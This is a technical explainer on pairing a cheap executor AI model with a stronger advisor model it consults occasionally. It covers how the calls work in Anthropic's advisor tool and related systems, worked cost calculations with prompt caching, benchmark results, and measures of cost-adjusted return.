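# Using a strong AI model as an occasional advisor to a cheaper one

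## The arrangement and its origins

In an executor-advisor arrangement, two AI models work on one task. The cheaper model, the executor, carries out the task from start to finish. The stronger, more expensive model, the advisor, gives guidance only when the executor calls it. Developers use the arrangement mainly to save money, because most steps in a long task are routine and paying for the stronger model on those steps brings little benefit.

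Suppose a user tells a cheap coding model, the executor, that the login code of a web service fails its tests. The executor runs the tests, gets three failures, and opens the login file and the test file. Before changing anything, it calls the advisor, which reads everything the executor has read and done so far. The advisor replies in a few hundred words that all three failures come from a function that compares times from two different time zones, and that the executor should repair that function and leave the tests alone. The executor makes the repair and runs the tests again, and they pass. Before reporting success, it calls the advisor again. The advisor now also reads the edit and the test output, and either agrees or points out something missing, such as another file with the same faulty comparison. The executor fixes anything missing and replies to the user, who need not know that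 a second model took part.

The bug is invented, but the steps follow the order recommended for coding work in *Advisor tool*, the AI company Anthropic's documentation for its commercial version of the arrangement. The cheaper model looks around, consults the advisor before writing anything, writes, saves its work, and on harder tasks consults the advisor again before finishing.

### Agents, turns and tokens

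A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model inside a program that acts on that text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents work much the same way. The program sends the model a prompt, and the model outputs either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for the program to do something such as run a command, open a file, or search the web. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the end of the prompt, and sends the full prompt to the model again. The loop stops when the model's output contains no tool call.

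A turn is one pass through this loop. Anthropic counts four turns in a small repair job: one to run the tests, one to read two files, one to edit and test again, and one for the closing message. Usage differs between companies, and Bolin uses "turn" for everything from the user's message to the final reply, which can include hundreds of tool calls. A limit of three consultations "per turn" is therefore much looser under Anthropic's definition.

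Models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. Providers charge by the token, and charge more for tokens the model writes than for those it reads. The transcript is the running record of the task, with the instructions, the model's output, the tool calls and their results. It has to fit into the context window, the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call, input and output together. When a transcript gets close to that limit, agent programs usually replace its older parts with a summary, which can lose instructions from early in the task.

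The model keeps no memory from one call to the next. Any task information it should use must be in the prompt, so the program sends the full transcript again at every turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the transcript holds 40,000 tokens after 20 turns, but the model has processed a total of 2,000 + 4,000 + … + 40,000 = 420,000. In general, over *n* turns that each add *k* tokens, the model processes *k* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens, so doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the total.

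Providers reduce this cost with prompt caching. They store a processed prompt and charge less for the input of a later request that begins the same way. The stored prompt works only for the model that processed it, so changing models mid-conversation loses it, as Bolin notes. An advisor called at turn 20 therefore has to process the whole transcript at its own higher rate. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, its coding agent, every consultation processes the entire transcript again, even if the advisor recently read most of it. The same question therefore costs more later in a task, when the transcript is longer.

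### Reinforcement learning

Some methods for deciding when to consult come from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error. *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) gives a compact account of it. At each step the learner observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training changes the policy to raise the total reward over an episode, which is one complete attempt at the task. In the video game Pac-Man, a state is the position of everything in the maze, an action is a move, and the reward is the points scored, such as 10 for eating a food pellet or 200 for eating a ghost. Many learners store their experience as a function *Q*(*s*, *a*), an estimate of the total reward that follows from taking action *a* in state *s*. For a small problem this can be a table with one entry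 for every state-action pair. The learner mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one, because otherwise it might never discover that an untried action is better. When there are too many states to list, a formula with adjustable weights replaces the table, and training adjusts the weights. Reinforcement learning of a language model does this on a vast scale. The same scheme applies directly to consultation, where the two actions are "call the advisor" and "carry on", and the reward is a point for a solved task minus a penalty for each call.

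### Four benchmarks

Tests of the arrangement keep returning to the same few benchmarks, sets of tasks with automatic grading:

- SWE-bench tests the repair of real software: Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, gathered 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects, and a repair counts if the relevant tests pass afterwards.
- Terminal-Bench tests work at a computer's command line, such as compiling code or configuring a system, with 89 hand-made tasks in the version that *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes.
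- τ²-bench ("tau-squared") tests customer service in retail, air travel and telecoms; in the telecoms part, which Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, added, the agent must also talk a simulated customer through steps on the customer's own phone.
- BrowseComp tests web research with 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but short and easy to check, as *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) explains.

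SWE-bench has several offshoots. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) explains that OpenAI and the benchmark's makers produced SWE-bench Verified because some of the original problems had vague descriptions or overly specific tests. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 problems in nine programming languages. Some of these sets are small. In a set of 89 tasks, each task is worth 1.1 percentage points, and in the 50-task subsets researchers often use, each is worth two. A gain of two or three points from adding an advisor may therefore come down to a couple of tasks, unless the experimenters ran each task several times.

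### From advice budgets to advisor tools

The idea of one program advising another is older than language models. Torrey and Taylor trace part of it to a 1996 dissertation by Jeffery Clouse, in which a learning program asks a teacher for help whenever its confidence is low. In their own 2013 paper, the teacher decided when to give advice and could give only a limited amount. A trained program watched a beginner play Pac-Man and could suggest a move at most 1,000 times, about half the number of steps in a single well-played game. The beginner practised for hundreds of games. The same amount of advice had different effects depending on when the teacher gave it. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a 2017 follow-up, gave the teacher its own policy for using a limited amount of advice.

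This work is the ancestor of today's call budgets, but the Pac-Man student was being trained. It learned from the advice, played its test games without the teacher, and in some pairings ended up better than the teacher. In the usual setup today, the executor's weights don't change, so the advice is lost once the transcript is gone. Price is now the reason to limit advice, but it wasn't for Torrey and Taylor. They had in mind future human students with limited patience and attention, and they worried that too much advice could hinder a student who differs from the teacher.

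Price became a consideration with large language models. Between 2023 and 2024, researchers built routers, which choose a cheap or a strong model for each question in advance, and cascades, which let the cheap model answer first and pass the question to the strong one if the answer looks poor. In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) place FrugalGPT, AutoMix and RouteLLM in this family. They object to using such systems for agents because the need for a stronger model often becomes clear only during the work, from an error message or a plan that stops making progress.

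The coding assistant Aider divided the work differently. *Separating code reasoning and editing* (September 2024) paired an "architect" model, which describes how to solve a problem, with an "editor" model, which turns the description into exact changes to files. With OpenAI's o1-preview as architect and a cheaper model as editor, the pair scored 85% on Aider's own benchmark, the best result at the time. This arrangement already has a strong model planning for a cheaper one, but the architect works on every task, easy or hard, so nobody has to judge when to call it.

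The agent products of 2025 and 2026 made consulting the strong model optional. Amp's *Oracle* announced that its coding agent, whose main model was Anthropic's Sonnet 4, could call OpenAI's o3 as a tool. o3 was good at debugging and review, and the tool could read files but not change them. Amp deliberately avoided instructions that pushed the agent too hard to use the tool, because each call added expense and delay. In October 2025 Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tried something similar with its own fast model, SWE-1.5, which could call Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 as a "smart friend".

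Anthropic released its advisor tool on 9 April 2026. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) named the two roles "executor" and "advisor". The executor was Haiku or Sonnet, the small and middle sizes of its Claude models, and the advisor was the larger Opus. The advisor returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. It calls no tools and writes nothing for the user. In the more common pattern, Anthropic noted, a large model splits up a job and hands the pieces to smaller ones, whereas here the small model runs the job and consults the large one. The company presented the tool as a packaged form of a pattern developers had already converged on, and Amp and Cognition had indeed built earlier versions.

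Five days later, GitHub (2026) released a variant called Rubber Duck, an experimental feature of its command-line coding agent in which a model from a different company's family reviews the main model's plans and work. GitHub argued that a different model catches different errors. LiteLLM, software that gives programs a common interface to many providers, now runs the same advisor loop with models from OpenAI, Google and others. Anthropic's rules now let Claude models of equal capability advise each other, so the advisor doesn't have to be the stronger model.

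*Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026), published on 22 April, reported that an experiment by Cognition, one of the pioneers, had saved money and time, but that SWE-1.5 was too weak for its role and judged poorly when to ask for help and what to ask. Yan wrote that pairs of frontier models did well in production, but that getting a much weaker model to use a strong one properly was still an open problem, probably one to be solved through training. Anthropic had just described its own version as a one-line change to a developer's code. Both accounts can be true, since the models were different, but they differ on how much of the difficulty a vendor's tool can spare the developer. Of two 2026 research projects on the problem, SWE-Protégé trained a small model to seek help and use it, while Sowietzki and colleagues left both models unchanged and trained a separate controller to decide when to call the stronger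 one.

### Three decisions

Anyone who sets up such a pair has to decide when the executor calls the advisor, what the advisor can read, and how much to spend.

Deciding when to call the advisor is hard because the decision naturally falls to the weaker model. Yan asks how a model can detect that it has reached its limits, and no one has a general answer. Sowietzki and colleagues add that uncertainty would be the wrong signal even if the executor could measure it well, because the executor may recover without help when it is unsure or be confident while heading for a wrong answer. The decision should depend on whether a call at that point would improve the final result enough to justify its cost, which nobody can observe directly at the time.

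The executor could send the advisor a short question, which uses few tokens but leaves out whatever the executor failed to notice. Anthropic's tool avoids this problem by sending the full transcript automatically; the executor only triggers the call and cannot add a question. Yan also favours sharing everything with a smart friend. But for a different job, reviewing finished code, he found that a model did best with no shared history, partly because long transcripts make models perform worse.

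Spending depends on the number of calls, the length of the advice, the advisor's price and the length of the transcript at each call. Anthropic's launch example capped calls at three, and Sowietzki and colleagues allowed four per task in their main experiments. A cap also affects timing, because a call used on the opening plan is not available when tests fail later. Even a well-timed, well-informed and affordable call achieves nothing if the executor ignores the advice. Sowietzki and colleagues saw this often enough in their experiments to treat it as a separate problem.

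## What passes between the two models in one consultation

In the login example, the executor has read the login file and its tests and is about to consult the advisor. With Anthropic's advisor tool, as Anthropic documents it in December 2026, the call runs as follows, normally inside a single request from the developer's program:

1. The executor outputs a tool call with the name "advisor" and an empty input. Anything it puts into the input never reaches the advisor.
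2. Anthropic's server builds a prompt for the advisor. The prompt holds Anthropic's own instructions for the advisor and, as quoted material, the executor's transcript: the developer's standing instructions, the descriptions of the tools, all earlier messages and tool results, and whatever the executor has written so far in the current turn.
3. The advisor reasons and writes its answer. It has no tools, so it cannot open another file or run the tests itself.
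4. The server drops the reasoning and puts the remaining text into the executor's transcript as the result of the tool call.
5. The executor continues from there, with the advice in its prompt.

The advisor receives the transcript as a quotation, so it reads the developer's instructions as a description of the cheaper model's task. A general instruction to keep answers short may therefore have little effect on it. Anthropic found that the advisor follows instructions much more reliably when they address it directly, and suggests including a line in the user's message that begins with "Advisor:" and asks for fewer than 80 words.

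The executor can ask the advisor a question in a similar way, by writing it just before the call so that it is part of the transcript. It can't attach a question to the call itself. Under Anthropic's suggested instructions, which rely on this, an executor that has found evidence contradicting earlier advice should call again, state both sides and ask which consideration decides the matter.

### The pause and failed calls

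The executor writes nothing while the advisor works. If a program displays the executor's text as it appears, the text stops suddenly. The program then receives only a keep-alive signal about every 30 seconds until the advice arrives all at once. Anthropic wants the executor to save its work to a file before a final check so that the file survives if the session ends during the wait.

Sometimes the server ends its response with the advisor call still pending. The developer's program then sends the conversation back unchanged, with the advisor still on the list of tools. The server makes the call, and the executor continues. If the executor has called both the advisor and one of the developer's own tools in the same turn, the program first runs its tool and returns the result. The server then calls the advisor.

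A call can also fail. The executor may have used up its permitted calls, the advisor model may be overloaded or unavailable, the call may time out, or the transcript may be too long for the advisor's context window. The developer may also have reached the limit on requests to the advisor model, which includes any direct use of that model. In all these cases the server returns an error code in place of the advice, and the executor continues without advice.

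An advisor error doesn't end the task, because the executor never handed the task over and still has the transcript and the tools. The error is like any other failed tool call, such as a web search that finds nothing. If the executor itself hits a request limit, the whole request fails.

The drawback is that a task can finish without any advice and look normal unless the developer checks the results for error codes. The most awkward case is an overlong transcript, because the server doesn't shorten it for the advisor. Once the transcript exceeds the advisor's context window, every further call will fail until something else shortens it.

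Claude Code shows the user less of this exchange. A line reading "Advising" appears with the advisor's name, then changes to report that the advisor has reviewed the conversation, has declined to advise, or was unavailable. The user can ask for a consultation in ordinary words, but Claude Code has no setting that forces or limits calls to the advisor. If Anthropic's server refuses the chosen pair of models, Claude Code resends the request without the advisor and shows no error, so the user can tell only from the absence of the "Advising" line.

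Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* describes a third version, used in its Managed Agents service. Each consultation runs as a separate thread that closes after delivering the advice. The user can interrupt this thread without stopping the main agent. If the consultation fails, the agent receives only a generic notice. Subagents, to which an agent delegates parts of a job, can't consult the advisor in this version, though they can in Claude Code.

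### Full transcript or focused question

*Learning to Ask* (Kim, Li and Lee, 2026) uses the opposite design, in which the advisor tool takes one question as input and the advisor sees nothing else. The executor, a small open model with seven billion parameters, may call the advisor once per problem. The problems come from mathematics contests and programming exercises.

When the question is good, this works well. One problem asks for the largest possible area of a symmetrical trapezoid whose two slanted sides have length 1 and whose longer base is twice the shorter. The executor called the shorter base *a* and worked out the area on its own:

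*A* = (3*a*/2) · √(1 − *a*²/4)

The executor then got stuck finding the value of *a* that makes the area largest, so it sent the advisor the formula and asked for that value. The advisor answered √2, and the executor substituted that into the formula and got the correct area, 3/2. The advisor didn't need the executor's earlier working because the formula already summarized it.

Without training, small models often leave essential information out of their questions to the advisor. One problem asked for the average test score in a class of 30, where 20 students scored 80, 8 scored 90 and 2 scored 100. The executor asked the advisor, "What is the total sum of all the scores from the class?" but didn't include the scores, so no model, however strong, could have given a useful answer. With the scores, the advisor could have answered 2,520, which the executor could have divided by 30 to get 84.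 Another executor asked how to tell whether all the numbers in a list can be brought to zero, but left out the rule for changing them, which made the problem difficult.

Kim and colleagues found that a substantial share of the untrained models' questions were incomplete in this way. On the problems where these models called the advisor, they often did worse than in matched runs without one. Incomplete questions are also hard to fix, because the advisor is instructed not to ask clarifying questions and the executor can call it only once. To address this, the researchers trained a separate model to write the questions.

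Sending the full transcript removes this risk. The scores are in the problem, so the transcript includes them even if the executor doesn't see that they matter. Like Anthropic, Sowietzki and colleagues gave their advisor everything, without summarising or cutting. Yan also favours sharing everything, and found that the weaker model did better when it asked a broad question, such as what it should do next, and let the stronger model decide what was worth discussing. A narrow question can steer the advisor towards the executor's misunderstanding.

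But the full transcript holds only what the executor has already found. Suppose the login code takes its time zone from a configuration file that the executor never opened. The advisor sees every step so far but not the fact that explains the bug. Yan reports that strong models in this position tend by default to make up theories. He argues that the advisor should instead tell the executor to open the file and ask again, which takes a second consultation. A full transcript is also long and expensive to process, and it passes the user's mistakes on to the advisor. Because Yan's code reviewer shared no history with the coding agent, it could question an insecure design that the user had asked for and the agent had accepted.

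Sending the advisor a focused question exposes less private information than sending it the whole problem. Kim and colleagues planted invented passwords and access keys in programming problems. The finished program had to output the secret in certain cases, so the executor needed it, but the advisor didn't. Sending the whole problem exposed the secret every time. When a small model tried to blank out the secrets before the problem was sent, they still got through in 54% of runs. The trained question-writer exposed them in 5.6% of runs, and in 0.1% after further training that gave no reward for a question containing a secret. Accuracy hardly changed with the further training, going from 34.8% to 34.1%.

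The test was favourable because the secrets were irrelevant to the method of solution, so a good question had no reason to mention them. If the private detail is itself the difficulty, leaving it out produces another useless question. The advantage also depends on who runs the models. Anthropic runs both the executor and the advisor, so a consultation doesn't pass the transcript to another company. A business that runs a small model on its own computers and buys advice from outside has much more to gain from keeping private details out of its questions.

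Nobody in this group has compared the two designs on the same tasks. Kim and colleagues compared theirs with routers, cascades and methods that switch models in the middle of an answer, and Yan gives no figures for his. Which design works better probably depends on the kind of task. A contest problem fits into a question, and when the trained question-writer was allowed a long reply, it increasingly sent the whole problem. In a long coding job, the relevant facts may be spread across a dozen files and test results, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a short question may miss them. Sending the full transcript is safer for agents doing such work.

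### Kinds and length of advice

In the login example, the first call produced a plan and the second a final check. The other kinds of advice Anthropic named at launch, corrections and stop signals, come mid-task. The advisor might send a correction when the executor has misread an error message and spent several turns on the wrong file. A stop signal tells the executor to give up what it is doing, perhaps because the tests can't pass without a password it doesn't have. Yan also wants the advisor to tell the executor to find out more when needed, and to raise important points the executor didn't ask about.

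In Anthropic's tool, all of these arrive as ordinary text. No separate field marks advice as a plan or a stop signal, so the developer's program can't automatically halt the task when the advice is to stop. The executor has to read the text and act on it.

Sowietzki and colleagues gave the final check more force. They built their system on Magentic-One, a program in which an orchestrator, itself a language model, gives the executor its instructions step by step. The moment of the call determines where the advice goes:

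- Before an ordinary step, the system adds the advice to the orchestrator's next instruction.
- When progress has stalled, it inserts the advice before the orchestrator makes a new plan.
- Before delivery, the advisor reviews the finished solution, and if it judges the work to be off track, the system allows one more round of revision.

An unfavourable final check therefore reopens the task, whereas in Anthropic's tool it only adds text for the executor to consider. In both systems, the executor can still ignore the advice.

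The advice is usually 400 to 700 tokens long, or roughly 300 to 500 words, according to Anthropic. The advisor's reasoning brings the total to 1,400 to 1,800 tokens, but the executor doesn't see that reasoning, so about two-thirds of what the advisor writes never reaches it. Output is much longer on harder problems. On a demanding reasoning test with no output limit, Anthropic measured averages of about 4,200 to 5,900 tokens per call.

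A developer can set a token limit that covers the advisor's reasoning and advice together. The server gives the advisor its remaining token count so that it can fit its answer to the limit. If the advisor runs out anyway, the server adds a note for the executor that the limit cut the advice short. Dropping the reasoning could hurt most then, because an advisor that has used all its tokens on reasoning has produced no advice. Kim and colleagues saw something similar with advisors that reason before answering. The executor generally still benefited from receiving the unfinished reasoning, but withholding it could make the executor's results substantially worse.

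### Advice the developer cannot read

With some advisor models, the developer never sees the advice. Claude Opus 4.8 returns plain text, but the newer Opus 5.5 returns an encrypted string that only Anthropic's server can decrypt. Anthropic keeps no copy of the advisor's output after the response, so the developer's program must store the string and include it, unchanged, each time it sends the conversation back. The server then decrypts the string and puts the readable advice into the executor's prompt. In Managed Agents, the program gets a placeholder instead.

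*Advisor* (Avilla, 2026), a worked example from Anthropic, shows such a case from the developer's side. The executor, Claude Sonnet 5, had to design the refund handling for a payment service. Phones on bad connections may send the same refund request twice, and the service would lose money if it paid both. The executor consulted Opus 5 once. The usage record for that call lists 603 input tokens and 2,468 output tokens. In place of the advice, the log has only a note that the advisor model's policy withholds it.

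Avilla had instructed the executor to say what it changed after a consultation, and it listed seven points. The service would now record each refund request before sending any money, so that a crash halfway through couldn't lead to a second payment. A separate check would stop the total refunds on a purchase from exceeding what the customer had paid. Avilla notes that the executor can read the advice even though it is hidden from the developer.

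It is harder to tell whether the advisor proposed the changes. The executor described the biggest one as a departure from its "initial draft", but the published log shows no draft before the consultation. If there was one, it existed only in the executor's hidden reasoning. Without the text of the advice, a developer investigating a failed task also can't tell whether the advisor was wrong or the executor ignored good advice. An advisor that returns plain text solves this, but some executors can only be paired with advisors whose output Anthropic encrypts.

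## What a consultation costs and how its return is measured

A call to the advisor is billed like any other call to that model. The developer pays for the transcript the advisor reads and for everything it writes, including the reasoning that never reaches the executor:

*cost of one call* = *L* · *i* + *A* · *o*

Here *L* is the length of the transcript in tokens, *A* is the length of the advisor's output, and *i* and *o* are the advisor's prices per input and output token. The total cost of a task is the cost of the executor's run plus the cost of all the advisor calls.

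Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.1, a model from its most expensive tier, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Suppose an executor consults Fable 5.1 twice during a coding task, first for a plan, when the transcript is 20,000 tokens long, and then for a final check, when it is 80,000. Each response is 1,600 tokens. The two calls use 100,000 input tokens, which cost $1.00, and 3,200 output tokens, which cost $0.16, for a total of $1.16. The final check accounts for $0.88 of this and the plan for $0.28, because the transcript is longer at the final check. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that newer model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, which would reduce the total to $0.93.

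The executor's run can cost less than the two consultations. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5* lists that model at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If it works for 40 turns, each adding 2,000 tokens to the transcript (400 of them its own output), its prompts total 1.64 million tokens, but prompt caching lowers the price of most of them. The model rereads 1.56 million stored tokens at a tenth of the input price ($0.31), processes and stores 80,000 new ones at 1.25 times the input price ($0.20), and writes 16,000 ($0.16). The run costs $0.67, a little over half the price of the consultations.

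The same calculation gives the price of letting the advisor do all 40 turns itself, with its own cache. Opus 5.5, a cheaper advisor, costs $4 and $20.

| Advisor | Sonnet 5 alone | Sonnet 5 with two calls | Advisor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | $0.67 | $1.83 | $2.19 |
| Opus 5.5 | $0.67 | $1.14 | $1.03 |

With Opus 5.5, the pair costs more than the strong model working alone. On its own, Opus processes each transcript token once at slightly over full price, then rereads it at a twentieth of full price. As an advisor, it processes 100,000 tokens at full price, and the executor still has to process the whole transcript.

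The task is invented, and the result depends on how much the executor writes. At 1,000 output tokens per turn instead of 400, Opus alone costs $1.51 and the pair costs $1.38. This is consistent with Anthropic's explanation that the pair saves money because the cheaper model writes most of the output. The table also assumes that both models need 40 turns, but a stronger model may need fewer, or may reason at greater length in each.

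A developer can easily overlook the advisor's part of the bill, because the totals at the top of Anthropic's usage record count only the executor's tokens. The documentation's sample record shows a total of 531 output tokens and lists the advisor's 1,612 on a separate line. At Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 prices, that line accounts for about four-fifths of the cost.

### When advice shortens the run

Advice can pay for itself by saving turns. A good plan removes the last turns of a task, which are the most expensive because the executor processes the longest transcript in them. In the example, a plan from Opus 5.5 costs $0.11 and pays for itself if the executor finishes in 35 turns instead of 40. A plan from Fable 5.1 costs $0.28 and has to save 13 turns to break even.

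Agents do waste turns on this scale. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), which reviews research on token use, reports that failed attempts use more tokens than successful ones, and that the extra tokens go to viewing the same files again, retrying in loops and continuing after a solution passes. An advisor might prevent the loops with a plan or end them with a stop signal. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that a careful task specification substantially lowers token use on some tasks, and an advisor's plan is a kind of late specification.

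The cleanest test of this effect comes from Sowietzki and colleagues, who ran 50 SWE-bench tasks with one consultation at the first opportunity and compared the results with executor-only runs. Total cost, including the advisor, fell from $11.48 to $10.90, so the executor's own cost must have fallen by more than the price of the advice. Success rose from 18% to 24%. On the other two benchmarks, the early plan raised total cost, from $9.76 to $11.34 on Terminal-Bench and from $5.07 to $5.69 on τ²-bench, where success also fell from 72.5% to 70%. An early plan can therefore shorten a run, but not reliably enough to count on in a budget.

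Advice can also make a run longer. When Sowietzki and colleagues let their trained controller choose when to consult the advisor, the SWE-bench bill rose by $10.61. The controller made 2.78 calls per task, and the researchers had measured an average price of about 4.9 cents per call, so the calls account for roughly $6.80 of the increase. Most of the rest probably came from extra work by the executor, which did another round of revision whenever the final check went badly.

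Anthropic reported at launch that adding an Opus advisor to Sonnet 4.6 cut the cost per task by 11.9% on SWE-bench Multilingual. But Sonnet had its reasoning mode on when it worked alone and off when it had the advisor. Reasoning is billed as output, so some of the saving may come from that switch. Anthropic's documentation explicitly describes a similar trade for coding, in which a Sonnet executor at medium effort (a setting for how much work the model puts in) with an Opus advisor matches Sonnet at default effort for less money.

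Small savings are also hard to detect. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that even frontier models cannot reliably predict how many tokens they will use on a coding task. Token use in that study varied up to 30-fold between runs of the same task, according to the summary in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026). With that much variation, a developer cannot reliably detect a 12% difference by comparing one run with an advisor to one without.

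### Whether input or output dominates

Anthropic charges five times as much per output token as per input token for every Claude model on its price list, so the input to a call costs more than the output once *L* exceeds 5*A*. For 1,600 tokens of output, this happens when the transcript exceeds 8,000 tokens. The executor's transcript in the example passes that length after four turns.

Anthropic nevertheless calls output the advisor's largest cost driver, which is correct for short transcripts. In the documentation's sample record, the advisor reads 823 tokens and writes 1,612, so output makes up 91% of the price of the call. Output's share is even larger in the refund-handling consultation described earlier. Hard reasoning problems also raise the transcript length at which input starts to cost more than output. Without an output limit, Anthropic measured 4,200 to 5,900 output tokens on such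 problems, which puts that threshold somewhere between 21,000 and 30,000 tokens.

Output is also the easiest part of the cost to cut. A limit of 2,048 tokens per call reduced the advisor's average output on those problems to about a seventh, and Anthropic detected no loss of accuracy in 40 runs per setting. At Fable 5.1's price, that saves roughly 20 cents a call. The same limit saves little on the final check in the worked example, where input accounts for $0.80 of the $0.88.

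Cognition made the opposite complaint in June 2026, when it introduced Devin Fusion, a system in which the strong model leads and delegates. According to ZenML's *Multi-Model Routing for Cost-Efficient AI Code Generation* (2026), Cognition objected that every call to an advisor tool, including its own earlier "smart friend", sends the full context to a model that has no stored copy of it. For long coding tasks, Cognition's argument is the stronger one, because most of the calls are far above the 8,000-token threshold. Vendors recommend an advisor for these same tasks.

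Mane (2026), in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, describes a related problem he calls the "verification tax". If a strong reviewer has to read everything the cheap model read, the review only moves the tokens to a more expensive model. He suggests showing the reviewer only the specification and the finished change. If those come to 4,000 tokens, the input for the final check falls from $0.80 to $0.04. This carries the same risk as asking the advisor a short question.

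Trimming the transcript may not save money. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results raised an agent's bill by 6.8%, because the agent spent extra turns working out what was missing and rereading it. An advisor without tools could not retrieve the missing material, so it would have to advise without it.

### Caching the advisor's input

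Anthropic's tool has a setting, off by default, that addresses part of Cognition's objection. When it is on, the server stores the advisor's prompt after each call. The next prompt begins with the entire previous one, so the user pays a lower price for the repeated text and the higher price only for the new text.

The opening call gains nothing, because the advisor can't use the executor's stored transcript, and storing costs extra. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to write tokens to a cache that lasts five minutes, and on most models 0.1 times to read them back. Take two calls with transcripts of *L*₁ and *L*₂ tokens, and measure the cost in tokens at the normal input price:

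- Without caching: *L*₁ + *L*₂
- With caching: 1.25*L*₁ + 0.1*L*₁ + 1.25(*L*₂ − *L*₁) = 0.1*L*₁ + 1.25*L*₂

Caching is cheaper if 0.25*L*₂ < 0.9*L*₁, or *L*₂ < 3.6*L*₁. The comparison omits the advisor's output because caching doesn't affect its cost.

Some newer models have lower cache read prices, 0.05 times the input price for Opus 5.5 and 0.025 times for Fable 5.1, which raise the factor of 3.6 to 3.8 and 3.9. The difference is small because almost all the cost of caching two calls comes from writing to the cache. In the worked example, the second transcript is four times as long as the first, so even with Fable 5.1 the input costs half a cent more than the $1.00 it costs without caching.

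Adding a mid-task correction at 50,000 tokens to the example changes the result. Input for the three calls costs $1.50 without caching and $1.02 with it, and caching makes the correction's input almost free. For any number of calls, five-minute caching saves money if the last transcript is shorter than 3.6 times the combined length of all the earlier ones.

All this assumes that the prompt is still in the cache. Martin (2026) notes in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* that the five minutes count from the start of the request. A plan and a final check may be half an hour apart. If the cache has expired, all of the advisor's input is charged at the cache-writing price, and the two calls in the example cost $1.25 in input. Anthropic also offers a cache that lasts an hour, but charges twice the input price to write to it. With two calls this can never save money,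 because the second transcript would have to be shorter than the first.

Anthropic's rule of thumb is to turn on caching only when a conversation is expected to have three or more calls. That is stricter than the formula, under which two calls at 40,000 and 80,000 tokens already save 13% at the usual read price. The caution is reasonable because the cache can expire between calls. For that pair, the cached prompt must still be available at the second call in about 65% of tasks for caching to save money on average. The time between calls matters as much as their number, since three calls spread over an hour satisfy Anthropic's rule but still lose money on a five-minute cache.

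A slow advisor can also make the executor lose its own cache. Martin warns that if an agent waits more than five minutes for a tool or another agent, its stored prompt expires and it has to write the whole prompt to the cache again. For an 80,000-token prompt, that raises the input cost of Sonnet 5's next turn from under 2 cents to 20 cents.

### Three measures of return

A bill means little without the success rate it bought. Sowietzki and colleagues place each arrangement between two reference runs, executor-only and advisor-only. Write *S* for the arrangement's success rate and *C* for its cost, with the subscripts *e* and *a* for the two reference runs:

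- Performance gap recovered (PGR) = (*S* − *S*ₑ) / (*S*ₐ − *S*ₑ)
- Cost share = (*C* − *C*ₑ) / (*C*ₐ − *C*ₑ)
- Excess recovery = PGR − cost share

On SWE-bench, the executor alone solved 18% of the tasks for $11.48, and the advisor alone solved 62% for $45.90. With the learned controller, the pair solved 48% for $22.09. The pair gained 30 of the 44 percentage points separating the executor from the advisor, a PGR of 68.2%. It cost $10.61 more than the executor alone, which is 30.8% of the $34.42 difference in cost between the two models. Excess recovery, the PGR minus this cost share, is 0.37.

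Assigning tasks to the two models at random gives zero excess recovery on average. If a program sends a randomly chosen fraction *q* of the tasks to the strong model, it closes on average a fraction *q* of the success gap and pays a fraction *q* of the cost gap, so PGR and cost share are equal. To solve 48% of the tasks, it would have to send 68.2% of them to the strong model, at a total cost of $34.95. The pair solved 48% for $22.09, which is $12.86 less. Random assignment on that budget would have solved about 32%.

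Comparing against this baseline identifies arrangements that look good only when cost is ignored. The cascade AutoMix solved 52% of the same tasks, more than the pair, but it cost $59.68, more than using the strong model for everything. Its PGR is 77% and its cost share is 140%, so its excess recovery is −0.63.

Beating a coin flip is a modest achievement, and the two reference runs depend on settings that the experimenter chooses. Sowietzki and colleagues ran their executor at low reasoning effort and their advisor at high. Martin shows how much this setting can matter. On the hardest 50 tasks of the coding benchmark FrontierCode, Fable 5 scored 11.5% for $5.35 per task at low effort and 30.9% for $19.00 at maximum. He also notes that a strong model at low effort can cost less than a weaker model at high effort. An arrangement with positive excess recovery may therefore still be a worse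 choice than the advisor model alone at a lower setting, and the three measures can't show this unless someone also runs the advisor that way.

The measures also become unstable when the two models have similar scores. In the SWE-bench test, solving one more or one fewer task in a single run of 50 changes PGR by 4.5 percentage points. If the models' scores were only five points apart, the same difference would change PGR by 40 percentage points.

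### A share of the strong model's score

Vendors tend to quote a simpler ratio. Anthropic said in 2026 that Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as its advisor reached about 92% of Fable 5's score on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark similar to SWE-bench but with longer tasks. Anthropic put the cost at 63% of Fable 5's, with roughly one call to the advisor per task. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* repeated these figures but gave no score for Sonnet 5 alone.

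Without Sonnet 5's score on its own, the 92% is consistent with almost any return from the advisor. If Sonnet 5 alone reached half of Fable 5's score, the advisor closed 84% of the gap between the two models. If it reached 80%, the advisor closed 60%. If it reached 92%, the advisor added cost without raising the score.

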